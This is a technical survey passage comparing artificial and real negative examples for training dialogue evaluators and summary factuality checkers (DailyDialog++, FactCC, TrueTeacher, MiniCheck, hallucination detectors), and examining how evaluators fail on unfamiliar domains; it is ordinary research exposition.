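Gupta and colleagues wanted negative examples that stay on topic but contain the mistakes that real systems make. They listed seven kinds of error found in the output of dialogue systems and in poor replies written by people. Some are inconsistencies, such as a wrong person or time. Others are specific to conversation. For instance, a speaker who is asked what starting salary they would expect replies, "If you work overtime, I will pay you extra salary," which is relevant but is something the other speaker would say.

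The first method, *mask-and-fill*, starts from the real reply, an utterance in the context, or a retrieved reply. It blanks out at least two stretches and has a version of the language model GPT-2 fill them in. This model is given the correct context during training but a random one when it generates negatives. In one example, the context asked about a hotel stay, and "I enjoyed a [blank] at the [blank]" became a garbled sentence about enjoying a marriage.

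The second method is *keyword-guided* generation, in which GPT-2 learns to write a reply from a context and some keywords. To make a negative example, Gupta and colleagues give it a random context and one to three keywords from the right context. For a question about how long it took to get a licence, the model wrote, "We will bring our license and documents." A variant called Key-sem replaces about half of the keywords with related words, so "christmas" may become "holidays".

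Both methods remove the topic shortcut. However, GPT-2 wrote at least part of every negative and people wrote the good examples, so an evaluator may again learn to predict the label from who wrote the response. Gupta and colleagues generated several versions of each mask-and-fill negative and kept the most fluent ones. This should reduce the problem, but one of the finished negatives for Steven's proposal still reads, "And what about the potatoes? Steven, i don't know."

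### DailyDialog++ and human-written adversarial replies

*Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* reports the largest experiment with human-written negatives and introduces the DailyDialog++ dataset. The dataset contains 19,071 contexts from DailyDialog, each with five relevant replies written by annotators. For 11,429 of the contexts, annotators also wrote five adversarial replies. They were told to use some words from the context, or related words, in a reply that does not fit. In one context a speaker says that push-ups are a piece of cake, and an adversarial reply is "Would you like to eat a piece of cake before gym?" Two other annotators checked each reply and removed or changed any that were acceptable or borderline, and another person made a final check.

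The paper also introduced DEB, a BERT model further pretrained on 727 million pairs of contexts and replies from Reddit, with random replies as negatives. This pretraining taught the model very little about adversarial negatives. It raised accuracy on DailyDialog++ from 72.65% to 84.16% when the negatives were random, but only from 58.10% to 59.82% when they were adversarial. Half of the test replies are relevant, so guessing would give 50%.

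The next experiment varied the negative examples used for training on DailyDialog++ itself. It included DEB, BERT+DNN (another name for the BERT-RUBER scorer), and RUBER-Large (a bigger version of RUBER's scorer).

| Evaluator | Negatives in training | Accuracy, random test (%) | Accuracy, adversarial test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEB | Random | 88.29 | 66.75 |
| DEB | Adversarial | 86.24 | 82.04 |
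| DEB | Both | 88.67 | 92.65 |
| BERT+DNN | Random | 74.67 | 60.14 |
| BERT+DNN | Adversarial | 60.49 | 87.67 |
| BERT+DNN | Both | 73.87 | 86.61 |
| RUBER-Large | Random | 82.35 | 68.94 |
| RUBER-Large | Adversarial | 63.99 | 90.49 |
| RUBER-Large | Both | 79.91 | 86.54 |

These accuracies make the failures look milder than they are because they include the relevant replies. After training on random negatives, DEB accepted about 88% of the relevant replies, so its accuracy of 66.75% means it rejected only about 46% of the adversarial ones.

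The failure in the opposite direction, from adversarial training to random tests, is just as bad. BERT+DNN, trained on adversarial replies, scored 87.67% on the adversarial test but 60.49% on the random one. Both tests contain the same relevant replies, so the gap comes entirely from the negatives. It implies that BERT+DNN rejected random replies 54 percentage points less often than adversarial ones, and so rejected at most 46% of the random replies. The same calculation gives at most 47% for RUBER-Large. Both evaluators had apparently learned to detect subtly unsuitable replies, yet they accepted most replies taken from entirely different conversations.

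DEB lost only about two points on random negatives after one pass over the adversarial data. It was pretrained on hundreds of millions of random replies, and the single pass did not erase what it had learned from them. RUBER-Large was also pretrained on random replies, but on far fewer, from a sample of 20 million contexts.

Mixing both kinds of negatives largely solves the problem on these two tests. DEB did best on both after mixed training. The other two evaluators scored between one and four points lower than the versions specialised for each test, a small loss compared with the collapse that mixed training avoids. Adding adversarial replies for only 100 contexts to DEB's random negatives raised the share of adversarial replies it rejected from 45.6% to 70.85%.

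### Quality or the annotators' style

An evaluator with high accuracy on both tests may have learned the annotators' style rather than quality, because the same annotators wrote the adversarial replies in the training and test sets, following the same instruction.

Length may help an evaluator tell adversarial replies, which average 13.8 words, from relevant ones, which average 10.13. If the lengths in both groups were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 words (an assumed figure), rejecting every reply longer than 12 words would be about 68% accurate. That is slightly better than DEB's accuracy on adversarial replies after training on random negatives. An evaluator might also use the fact that adversarial replies repeat words from the context, often in a different sense.

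Either cue would explain why BERT+DNN and RUBER-Large accepted so many random replies after adversarial training, because a random negative is a normal reply of normal length that repeats few words from the context. A response-only test, which hides the context from the evaluator, would help to separate the two explanations, since the evaluator could still detect style and length but not repeated words. The DailyDialog++ paper does not include one. It tests its evaluators on three other corpora, but with random negatives, so those results do not show whether adversarial training carries over to other kinds of poor reply.

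DEB's jump after 100 contexts also looks more like the discovery of a simple cue than a new understanding of conversation, although DEB may already have had the relevant knowledge and needed only a little training to use it. A model can detect what is wrong with the adversarial replies without special training. In *DRE* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 rejected 97.40% of the adversarial replies it was given from DailyDialog++, while a small model trained on the dataset rejected 90.28%. The small model still had the higher overall accuracy, 91.05% against 88.91%, because it accepted 91.83% of the relevant replies and GPT-4 accepted only 80.43%. The small model's higher acceptance rate may reflect a better sense of how varied good replies can be, as Zhao and colleagues believe, or familiarity with the way these annotators write. GPT-4 may also have applied a stricter standard.

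Ratings of real system output give a better test, because no annotator wrote those replies to follow set instructions. The most useful comparison comes from Gupta and colleagues, who trained the same BERT model with seven sets of negatives. One set had only random negatives. In the other six, each context had five random negatives and five of another kind. They then compared the model's scores with 1,500 human ratings, mostly of generated responses but also of 100 retrieved and 100 human-written ones.

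| Negatives in training | Accuracy, random test (%) | Accuracy, adversarial test (%) | Spearman correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random only | 89.34 | 77.82 | 0.313 |
| Random + similar to the real reply | 89.32 | 79.05 | 0.315 |
| Random + BM25 | 87.68 | 84.42 | 0.350 |
| Random + mask-and-fill | 88.32 | 87.45 | 0.361 |
| Random + human-written | 88.04 | 91.22 | 0.371 |
| Random + rule-based edits | 88.60 | 77.23 | 0.388 |
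| Random + Key-sem | 89.31 | 87.02 | 0.401 |

Human-written adversarial replies taught the evaluator something about quality, since training on them raised its correlation with human judgments from 0.313 to 0.371. But this gain is modest next to the 13-point rise in accuracy on the adversarial test, and negatives from GPT-2 did at least as well. Rule-based edits swap pronouns, names and numbers in the real reply, negate sentences and add noise. Training on them did not improve accuracy on the adversarial test, yet it produced the second-highest agreement with people. Across the seven sets of negatives, the rankings by adversarial accuracy and by agreement with people have a Spearman correlation of only 0.29.

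Gupta and colleagues suggest that real systems contradict themselves and get facts wrong more often than the annotators' adversarial replies do, and that people find it hard to imitate machine errors. This fits the density ratio, because negatives are most useful when they resemble the responses the evaluator will later judge. With 1,500 ratings, the standard error of a correlation near 0.4 is about 0.02, so the order of the top few methods is uncertain. The ratings also cover only DailyDialog.

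Accuracy on random negatives is an equally poor guide to agreement with human ratings. BERT+DNN classified 74.67% of the replies correctly in the random test of DailyDialog++, but its scores had a Spearman correlation of only 0.01 with human ratings of responses from five generators. Ghazarian and colleagues had reported a correlation of 0.55. DEB reached 0.52 on the same responses as BERT+DNN.

### Replies written by large language models

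Since 2022, researchers have also used large language models to write adversarial negatives. Lee and colleagues gave GPT-3 two contexts from DailyDialog++ with their human-written adversarial replies, followed by a new context and an instruction to write five irrelevant responses containing that context's keywords. This cost about $0.03 per context, roughly a tenth of what human writers cost. The wording of the instruction matters, because GPT-3 wrote emotionally negative replies when they replaced "irrelevant" with "negative".

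They tested these negatives by training models to pick the real reply out of six candidates. With adversarial candidates, a BERT model trained only on random negatives ranked the real reply first 67.4% of the time. This rose to 85.6% with mask-and-fill, 93.7% with GPT-3's negatives and 95.4% with human-written ones. GPT-3's negatives seem almost as good as human ones, but GPT-3 had examples of the annotators' work to imitate, and the test consists of more of that work. Nine example contexts were enough to reach 93.8%, which also suggests that a high score on this test can come from a pattern that is easy to copy.

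Lee and colleagues also tested on PersonaChat, a corpus of chats between people playing assigned characters, where the adversarial candidate is an utterance copied from the context. Training with GPT-3's negatives raised the share of correct choices from 31.6% to 68.4%. The test negatives differ from those used in training, so the model had learned more than the style of the replies in DailyDialog++. But every word of a copied utterance appears in the context, so simply penalizing shared words would also help on this test.

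On PersonaChat, the same training lowered accuracy in selecting among random candidates from 81.5% to 77.4%, even though half of the negatives were still random. On DailyDialog++, accuracy fell with the pretrained model ELECTRA but not with BERT or RoBERTa. Lee and colleagues call this a limitation they cannot yet explain. Mixing kinds of negatives therefore reduces the conflict between them but does not always remove it.

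Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 write both good and adversarial replies for PersonaChat and Topical-Chat. For the adversarial replies, their 2025 prompt repeats the 2020 DailyDialog++ instruction to reuse words from the context. In a conversation about the best films of 2018, for example, one adversarial reply is about one of the best pizzas the speaker had that year.

Having the same model write both kinds of reply is a sensible precaution because it makes authorship a weaker cue to the label. But in both training sets, the good replies outnumber the adversarial ones by exactly the number of contexts, which suggests that Zhao and colleagues kept the original human reply to each context as an additional good example. If so, every human-written reply in the training data is good, and an evaluator could still learn to rate a reply as good because a human wrote it.

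### Acceptable replies labelled as poor

All of these methods sometimes produce false negatives. For DailyDialog++, annotators checked 500 random negatives and confirmed that 95% were irrelevant, so about 25 were false negatives. The developers had avoided short replies that would suit almost any context, so false negatives are probably more common in datasets that include such replies.

Methods that search for close negatives raise the risk of labelling a good reply as bad, because the replies closest to a good reply include other good replies. Lan and colleagues illustrate PONE with the real reply "Weather reports say it is going to rain for a week," for which PONE chose the negative "It may rain again later today." The negative probably answers the same question.

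An invented example shows how much this can distort the score. Suppose one group of acceptable replies makes up 10% of real replies to a context and 0.1% of the corpus. With random negatives, the optimal score for these replies is 10/(10 + 0.1), or 0.99. Suppose a PONE-like sampler instead chooses negatives from a large pool in which this group has a similarity of 0.9 to the real reply and everything else has 0.6. At t = 0.1, the group makes up 2.0% of the negatives and its score falls to 0.84. At t = 0.05, it makes up 29% and the score falls to 0.26, although the replies are as good as before. Bak and Oh's sampling has a similar weakness, because something A says later in a conversation might have been a good reply now.

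Measured rates of false negatives depend heavily on checking. Lee and colleagues had three people judge each of the five negatives for 100 contexts. They found false negatives in 1.4% of the human-written replies, 2.4% of those from mask-and-fill and 4.2% of GPT-3's. These rates can't be compared with the 5% for random negatives in DailyDialog++, because different people applied different procedures. The human-written replies had also passed several rounds of checks. The same judges classed 47.4% of the human-written replies as no harder than random negatives, so avoiding false negatives may have made many of them easy.

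GPT-3's replies had no such checks for meaning. In the example Lee and colleagues use to explain their prompt, a speaker asks how to prepare for a job interview. One of GPT-3's supposedly irrelevant answers is "Did you remember to register for the interview?", which a helpful friend might well say.

False negatives (acceptable replies labelled as poor) do more harm than ordinary noise if they share a recognisable origin. If an acceptable reply by GPT-3 is labelled 0 and an acceptable reply by a person is labelled 1, the evaluator cannot use quality to tell them apart. It can fit both labels only by using some trace of where the replies came from, so training on these examples directly rewards that shortcut.

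Gupta and colleagues tried to prevent false negatives while generating replies. Their mask-and-fill model is not allowed to put the original words back into the gaps, and it is a hundred times less likely to use closely related ones. They also discard any result that differs from the original by fewer than two content words. Lee and colleagues propose softer labels as future work, so that a doubtful negative would count as only partly poor. PONE relabels only its additional good examples, not its negatives. It bases the new labels on the scorer's own scores, so any shortcut the scorer has already learned will affect them.

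## Artificial errors and real errors in summary checkers

A summary checker tests whether a document supports everything in a summary of it. As with dialogue metrics, labelling enough faulty examples by hand is too expensive, so developers have usually generated the errors artificially. A checker trained this way can find nearly all the errors that the same method produces and still do no better than chance on errors made by real summarisers.

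A summary checker tests whether the article supports the summary, not whether the summary is true. If an article gives the wrong date for a battle, a summary that repeats the date passes and a summary that corrects it fails. The task is closer to natural language inference (NLI), in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. But most NLI datasets pair single short sentences, while one sentence of a summary may draw on several parts of a long article. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, trained BERT on the NLI dataset MNLI and got a balanced accuracy of 51.51% on real summary sentences. Balanced accuracy averages the share of supported summaries accepted and the share of unsupported ones rejected, so guessing gives 50% however rare errors are.

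The scores from 2019 to 2024 are no longer a good guide to how well checkers perform, because both summarisers and checkers now use much stronger models. The experiments are still the best controlled comparisons of artificial and real errors.

### FactCC and errors made by rule

Kryściński and colleagues then built their own checker, FactCC, from 1,003,355 training examples that nobody labelled by hand. A program picks a sentence from a news article in the CNN/DailyMail collection, which the article obviously supports. A back-translation of the sentence also counts as supported. The program then makes unsupported versions by rule:

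- It swaps a name for another from the article, so "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" becomes "Charlton coach Bordeaux".
- It swaps a number, so a lien of $12.6 million becomes one of $3.45 million.
- It swaps a pronoun, so "his estranged wife" becomes "your estranged wife".
- It adds or removes a negation, so "Snow was predicted" becomes "Snow wasn't predicted".

Finally, it repeats or drops random words in examples of both kinds, so this noise does not give the label away.

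These errors take almost no work to label, because the program knows which words it changed. They are also easy to recognise. The rules treat people, places and institutions as one group, so they can produce a coach called Bordeaux, which is visibly wrong even without the article. And since every supported example is an article sentence or a close paraphrase of one, a checker can do well by finding the most similar sentence in the article and looking for a changed word. This method helps little with a summary that merges facts from three paragraphs into a new sentence. Such sentences are rare in the training data, so training hardly constrains the scores the checker gives them.

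The rules were a reasonable choice for 2019. Kryściński and colleagues had found that the summarisers of the time mostly paraphrased single sentences, and that their most common errors were in names, numbers and pronouns. One summariser, given an article about Nyia Parler, the mother of a quadriplegic man, produced "Quadriplegic man Nyia Parler". On 503 sentences from ten summarisers, FactCC reached a balanced accuracy of 74.15%, far above the model trained on MNLI. Most of its mistakes involved violations of common sense, which people spot at once but are hard to express as rules.

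### How real summarisers go wrong

*Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (Goyal and Durrett, 2021) compared artificial errors with real ones in two news collections. Summaries in CNN/DailyMail stay close to the wording of the article. In XSum, the reference summary is the opening sentence of a BBC article, and the summariser receives only the rest, which often lacks details found in that sentence. An earlier study estimated that about 75% of XSum's reference summaries contain unsupported content, so a summariser trained on them learns to invent details.

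Summarisers' errors differ between datasets. Goyal and Durrett annotated 100 XSum summaries by BART, then a leading summariser, and found that 60% of its errors added information from outside the article. FactCC's rules take their replacement names and numbers from the article itself, so they rarely produce this kind of error. In the CNN/DailyMail sample, only 14% of summaries contained errors, and most of the errors came from shortening or merging sentences. One summary said two boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in a hospital after a trip there.

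Goyal and Durrett trained checkers on three kinds of data. The first was rule-made errors in the style of FactCC. For the second, they had a paraphrasing model reword human-written summaries and used its tenth-best output, assuming that low-ranked outputs tend to change the original meaning. The third was a small set of real XSum summaries in which people had highlighted the unsupported words. The table gives balanced accuracy, with ranges covering three checker designs.

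| Training data | Examples | New errors of the same artificial kind (%) | Real CNN/DailyMail summaries (%) | Real XSum summaries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-made errors | about 50,000 per collection | 94–96 | 72–77 | 51–54 |
| Low-ranked paraphrases | 40,000 per collection | 91–98 | 64–72 | 52–54 |
| Human-labelled XSum summaries | 2,000 | – | 56 at best | 66–79 |

With 500 test summaries, the standard error is at least 2 percentage points, so the artificially trained checkers were barely distinguishable from guessing on XSum. The paraphrases were meant to resemble a generator's mistakes more closely than swapped names do. But they were no real improvement on XSum and were worse on CNN/DailyMail, so errors written by a model are not necessarily realistic.

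The 2,000 human labels did much better, partly because of the highlighting. The best checker, which judges each grammatical link between two words, reached 78.7% when it learned from the highlighted words. A checker that learned only whether each whole summary was right or wrong reached 65.6%. The rule-made data also marks exactly which words are wrong, but the same two checkers scored only 51.2% and 50.9% on XSum when trained on it. Detailed labels seem to help only if they mark the right kind of error.

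On CNN/DailyMail, accuracy on new artificial errors rose steadily during training while accuracy on real summaries fluctuated, so a developer could not have used the artificial errors alone to decide when to stop training.

The human-trained checkers had one advantage, since their training and test summaries came from the same summarisers. Goyal and Durrett tested whether this mattered by leaving each of four summarisers out of training in turn and testing on its summaries. Balanced accuracy averaged 79.7%, compared with 79.2% when training included some of that summariser's output, so the checker had not just learned patterns specific to particular systems. But all four summarisers were trained on XSum, and the 56% on CNN/DailyMail shows that the labels helped little elsewhere.

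### Older and newer summarisers

Real errors also change as summarisers improve. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, pooled nine sets of human judgements into a benchmark called AggreFact and sorted the summaries by the age of the system that wrote them. The old group consists mainly of systems from before the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. A middle group contains early Transformers, and the newest group contains BART, PEGASUS and T5, which are themselves old by now. These are balanced accuracies on CNN/DailyMail, in per cent:

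| Checker | Old summarisers | Early Transformers | BART, PEGASUS, T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | 65.2 | 64.3 | 63.7 |
| DAE | 69.7 | 67.9 | 59.4 |
| SummaC-ZS | 76.3 | 76.5 | 63.3 |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9 | 69.8 | 70.3 |
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 69.1 | 61.6 |
| ChatGPT, asked for a verdict | 74.3 | 64.5 | 66.2 |

On the old summaries, QAFactEval is 15 points better than QuestEval. On the newest it is 2 points worse, and in a separate test with a single cut-off score for each checker, the two were too close to rank. A pooled score would hide this, because old systems wrote about 70% of the test summaries. Weighting the three columns by number of summaries gives QAFactEval roughly 76% and QuestEval 65%. Most of that apparent improvement comes from catching errors, such as repetition, that newer summarisers had stopped making.

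This is not clear evidence that the checkers had overfitted, because ChatGPT, which had no special training on summary errors, also did worse on newer summaries. Across the four prompts Tang and colleagues tried, its accuracy fell by an average of 16 points from the old group to the newest, compared with 10 points for the five trained checkers. Newer errors were probably just harder to find. On XSum there was no consistent drop.

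On XSum, training on human labels for older systems carried over to newer ones. DAE, Goyal and Durrett's link-by-link checker, was trained on such labels and reached 73.1% on XSum summaries from the newest group of systems, the best result of the nine checkers. It reached only 59.4% on CNN/DailyMail.

Labels for real errors can also differ between datasets. Tang and colleagues found 98 summaries that had different labels in two of the source datasets, and corrected the labels by hand.

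### Real summaries labelled by a large model

Using a large language model to label real summaries avoids both unrealistic made-up errors and expensive human labels. *TrueTeacher* (Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues, 2023) trained five summarisers of different sizes on XSum and had them summarise CNN/DailyMail articles. FLAN-PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, then judged whether each article supported its summary. This produced about 1.4 million labelled examples, in which any errors came from the summarisers themselves.

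To compare the methods fairly, Gekhman and colleagues drew 100,000 examples from each, all based on CNN/DailyMail articles, and trained the same 11-billion-parameter model on each set. The baseline was the same model trained on ANLI, a human-written NLI dataset. The scores are ROC-AUC, the percentage of cases in which a randomly chosen supported summary outscores a randomly chosen unsupported one, so random guessing scores 50.

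| Training data | How the errors arise | Tested on CNN/DailyMail | Tested on XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | People write them | 81.1 | 85.0 |
| FactCC | Rules | 81.2 | 65.1 |
| DocNLI | Word and name replacement | 81.7 | 81.1 |
| FactEdit | A model fills gaps | 80.7 | 66.2 |
| Falsesum | A model fills gaps | 87.2 | 69.7 |
| TrueTeacher | Real summarisers make them | 86.2 | 85.7 |

Falsesum looks like the best method on CNN/DailyMail, but on XSum it scores far below a baseline given no summaries in this training. FactCC's data beat NLI data on CNN/DailyMail in 2019, with a much smaller model, but no longer do so even there. TrueTeacher is the only method that improved on the baseline in both tests, but XSum was not entirely new to it because its summarisers had learned their style from XSum. DocNLI relies on crude replacements yet lost almost nothing on XSum, which is hard to reconcile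 with any simple rule about artificial errors.

Realism explains only part of TrueTeacher's advantage, because many artificial "errors" are not errors. For example, Falsesum changed a firetruck "nearly swallowed by sinkhole" to one nearly swallowed by water, but the article describes the sinkhole as waterlogged. Gekhman and colleagues therefore had FLAN-PaLM relabel Falsesum's examples without changing the text. With ANLI also in the training data, relabeling raised the average score over five test sets from 80.8 to 85.3. Training on TrueTeacher's real summaries gave 86.4 with FLAN-PaLM's own labels, and 85.5 when those labels were corrupted until they were about as unreliable as Falsesum's. Better labels alone or real summaries alone brought at least 80% of the gain, so wrong labels had done about as much harm as unrealistic text.

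TrueTeacher's labels are too lenient. When experts checked 100 examples, they disagreed with 10 of the 50 "supported" labels but only 1 of the 50 "unsupported" ones. The data may also contain a shortcut, because FLAN-PaLM labelled 68% of the smallest summariser's output unsupported, compared with 14% of the largest's. A checker could reach a balanced accuracy of 65% on the full training set just by recognising the smallest summariser's writing and rejecting all of it. TrueTeacher's good results on summaries by other systems suggest that it learned much more than this.

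### Documents built around a claim

*MiniCheck* (2024) returns to artificial data, but changes the document instead of the claim. GPT-3.5 splits a human-written claim into single facts, and GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact that support it only in combination. If the fact is that a bridge is older than a church, one sentence would date the bridge and the other the church. GPT-4 then writes a document containing all these sentences, and another with one of them left out. It also checks that the second document no longer supports the claim.

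The same claim therefore occurs with both labels, depending on the document, so a checker cannot predict the label from odd wording in the claim, as it could with FactCC's coach called Bordeaux. The method also pairs the documents with shorter claims made from some of the facts, so one document can support some claims and not others. The number of facts in a claim remains a weaker cue, because a claim that combines more facts is more likely to include the missing one. This is also true of real claims, so relying on it does less harm.

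A second procedure makes the documents more natural. It starts with human-written text, has GPT-4 summarise a section, and deletes the sentences of that section one at a time to see which facts are no longer supported. The two procedures together produced only 14,000 examples, and the developers added 21,000 from ANLI.

The MiniCheck paper tested transfer more broadly than most earlier work. Its benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, combined ten human-labelled datasets covering news, dialogue, science and health, mostly with text from recent language models and no inserted errors. With one cut-off score for all ten, the best MiniCheck model averaged a balanced accuracy of 74.7%. AlignScore, trained on 4.7 million examples, reached 70.4%, and GPT-4 reached 75.3% at more than 400 times the cost. A model of the same size and type as the best MiniCheck model, but trained only on 163,000 ANLI examples, reached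 61.4%. Careful construction of the training data apparently mattered more than quantity or surface realism, since MiniCheck's training documents do not read like ordinary journalism.

### Synthetic training data since 2025

Developers still insert errors deliberately. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) gives the usual reasons, which are that natural errors are infrequent and unpredictable, vary between models, and cost a lot to annotate. The field now mostly calls them *hallucinations*, and large language models have replaced the rules:

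- *FactCG* (2025) adds examples that require several steps of reasoning to MiniCheck's data. It tests them on LLM-AggreFact, since expanded to 11 datasets, but tunes the cut-off score separately on labelled examples from each dataset, so the test does not show how the checker would do on an unfamiliar one.
- *HAD* (2025) has GPT-4o alter correct outputs according to a list of error types. GPT-4o then checks its own work, which leaves 90,088 examples.
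- *From Detection to Diagnosis* (2026) starts from 4,500 Wikipedia documents. One model sets tasks, and another writes the responses and inserts the errors. The resulting data serve to train a detector with 4 billion parameters.

If a single model inserts all the errors, a detector might learn to recognise that model's edits, as dialogue evaluators can with machine-written negatives. *HalluPeer* (2026) tested this on scientific peer reviews instead of summaries. Detectors trained on errors inserted by Qwen3-32B were tested on errors inserted by Mistral and Llama models. On the first of three tasks, their F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of errors found, changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. The three models used the same list of error types and the same procedure, so the test rules out reliance on one model's style but not on features that the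 shared list and procedure produce.

*HalluPeer* also tests its detector on natural errors. Annotators found 20 genuine hallucinations in 1,161 reviews from the NeurIPS conference, and the detector caught all 20, with a false alarm rate of 22.1%. If each error was in a different review, the detector also flagged about 250 reviews without hallucinations, so only about 1 alarm in 14 was right. With only 20 errors in the test, the true detection rate could also be around 85%. The detector did transfer to natural errors, but a person would still have to read every flagged review because most of the alarms were false.

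How hard artificial errors are to detect depends heavily on how developers make them. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) studied detectors that use vectors to compare the meaning of an answer with that of its source. The detectors raised no false alarms when the errors were answers swapped between questions, but their false alarm rate was 100% on HaluEval, where ChatGPT had written the errors. The paper calls the HaluEval errors real, whereas Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, class them as synthetic because ChatGPT produced them on purpose. They reserve "natural" for errors a model makes while doing its ordinary task, and warn that success on synthetic errors may not carry over to natural ones.

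*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison on human-labelled output, with 6,461 examples from six datasets. A detector trained on the RAGTruth dataset had an F1 of 0.835 at marking the unsupported words in RAGTruth's own summaries, but only 0.323 on FaithBench, which contains summaries by ten recent language models. Part of that gap comes from the measure, because the benchmark appears to average F1 over examples and to give full marks for flagging nothing in a clean summary, and RAGTruth summaries contain few errors. FAVA, a detector trained on other data, had a similar gap, scoring 0.761 on RAGTruth and 0.310 on FaithBench.

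A newer 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck shows how well artificial training data now work. It had an F1 of 0.737 at deciding which sentences of a summary contain errors, slightly above the 0.726 scored by GPT-5-mini, a small general model that works from a prompt. But more than half of the benchmark's summaries come from systems that predate large language models, a problem AggreFact also had. On summaries written by language models, GPT-5-mini led by 0.493 to 0.378 in FaithBench, but MiniCheck led by 0.730 to 0.569 in RAGTruth. Over all six tasks in the benchmark, GPT-5-mini led by 0.691 to 0.632.

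Some of the remaining errors are mistakes in the human labels. GPT-5-mini missed 2,524 of the 10,066 passages that annotators had marked as unsupported. Huang and Lane had a larger model, GPT-5.4, classify these misses, and it attributed 64% of them to annotator mistakes. No person checked these classifications, but if they are even roughly right, the benchmark understates how well the best current detectors work.

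## How the domain of the training data limits the evaluator

Trained evaluators often do much worse on text from an unfamiliar source. For instance, Goyal and Durrett's summary checkers, trained on human-labelled XSum summaries, did well on XSum but performed close to chance on CNN/DailyMail. Researchers usually attribute this to a change of *domain*. In the thesis *Toward Domain-Specific Machine Translation and Quality Estimation Systems*, Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami (2026) notes that the word can refer to a text's topic, genre or origin, and chooses origin because it is observable and reproducible.

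Under that definition, datasets from different domains usually also differ in which systems generated the responses, who rated them and what instructions the raters followed. An evaluator may therefore do worse on a new dataset for reasons that have nothing to do with its training data. Much of the evidence on dialogue metrics does not separate these reasons, though the best work on translation metrics tries to.

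### Dialogue metrics on unfamiliar conversations

In *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*, Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021) ran 23 metrics on 10 datasets of rated conversations. Until then, developers had mostly tested their metrics on different data, so nobody could compare the results. The table gives Pearson correlations with human ratings of single responses for BLEU-4 and four trained metrics, with each trained metric's training corpus in brackets. GRADE measures how well the topics of a response follow from those of the context, and USR combines separate models of fluency, relevance and the use of facts.

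| Test set | BLEU-4 (none) | MaUdE (PersonaChat) | BERT-RUBER (DailyDialog) | GRADE (DailyDialog) | USR (TopicalChat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaChat | 0.135 | 0.345 | 0.266 | 0.358 | 0.440 |
| ConvAI2 | 0.003 | 0.351 | 0.309 | 0.566 | 0.501 |
| TopicalChat | 0.216 | 0.044 | 0.342 | 0.200 | 0.412 |
| EmpatheticDialogues | −0.051 | 0.007 | 0.163 | 0.330 | 0.264 |
| Twitter | 0.131 | 0.195 | 0.204 | 0.119 | 0.184 |
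| DailyDialog, from GRADE's developers | 0.075 | −0.036 | 0.134 | 0.278 | 0.057 |
| DailyDialog, from PredictiveEngage's developers | – | 0.104 | – | 0.600 | 0.582 |
| DailyDialog, from HolisticEval's developers | – | 0.275 | – | 0.678 | 0.589 |

(The last two sets have no references, which BLEU and BERT-RUBER need.)

MaUdE seems to have overfit to one domain. It does reasonably well on PersonaChat, its training corpus, and on ConvAI2, a modified version of PersonaChat. On TopicalChat, EmpatheticDialogues and the first DailyDialog set, its correlations are indistinguishable from zero. Yeh and colleagues think this is probably because of its training data.

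The other results don't fit this pattern. GRADE was trained on DailyDialog, yet its correlation is 0.278 on the DailyDialog set that its developers collected and 0.566 on ConvAI2. USR does better on PersonaChat and ConvAI2 than on TopicalChat, where it was trained, and its correlation is 0.057 on one DailyDialog set and 0.582 on another. Even MaUdE's correlation ranges from −0.036 to 0.275 across the three DailyDialog sets.

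GRADE's developers collected ratings for ConvAI2, DailyDialog and EmpatheticDialogues. Five metrics trained on DailyDialog or DailyDialog++ (GRADE, BERT-RUBER, PONE, DEB and USL-H) all correlate less with the ratings on DailyDialog than on the other two datasets. If a match between training and test corpus were the main influence, they should have done best on DailyDialog.

Metrics with no training on dialogue ratings or negatives vary just as much. BLEU-4 falls from 0.216 on TopicalChat to −0.051 on EmpatheticDialogues. FED, a metric that uses the chatbot model DialoGPT without further training, ranges from −0.124 on TopicalChat to 0.485 on HolisticEval's DailyDialog set. Differences between test sets can evidently produce swings this large by themselves.

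### What else differs between the test sets

The three DailyDialog sets probably differ most in the quality of their generators. Older neural networks (LSTMs) wrote the responses in HolisticEval's set, and many of their mistakes are easy to spot. PredictiveEngage's set combines LSTM responses with human-written ones, so its good and poor responses differ even more. GRADE's set uses a stronger Transformer generator and a retrieval system that picks human-written replies, which makes the responses harder to rank. This would explain why nearly every reference-free metric does worse on GRADE's set than on the other two.

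An evaluator's performance also depends on whether the responses were retrieved or generated. USR's scores have a correlation of 0.402 with ratings of retrieved responses but only 0.130 with ratings of generated ones. For the metric FlowScore, the correlations are −0.059 and 0.236. A test set with more retrieved responses would therefore favour USR over FlowScore, whatever the test set's subject.

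Contexts also differ in length, averaging 236 words in the TopicalChat set and about 25 in GRADE's DailyDialog set. Yeh and colleagues found that many metrics got worse as contexts grew longer, especially those built on BERT. Length could explain MaUdE's failure on TopicalChat, but not its failure on DailyDialog and EmpatheticDialogues, where contexts are short. MaUdE also works on PersonaChat, even though contexts there average 98 words.

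HolisticEval's raters judged only whether a response was coherent with its context, while raters for most other datasets judged overall quality. A metric that measures only coherence, but measures it well, will score better against coherence ratings than against ratings of overall quality.

Finally, developers may tune a metric to the data they test it on. Yeh and colleagues observe that most metrics do best on the datasets where they were first evaluated, and suggest that developers had those datasets in mind when choosing a design or adjusting settings. HolisticEval is the most extreme case. It was trained on DailyDialog, and its correlation is 0.670 on its own DailyDialog test set, but 0.368 on PredictiveEngage's and 0.025 on GRADE's, which also come from DailyDialog. It seems to fit one test set much better than it fits the domain, though the narrower ratings in that set may also have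 raised the correlation.

### Comparisons that remove some of the confounds

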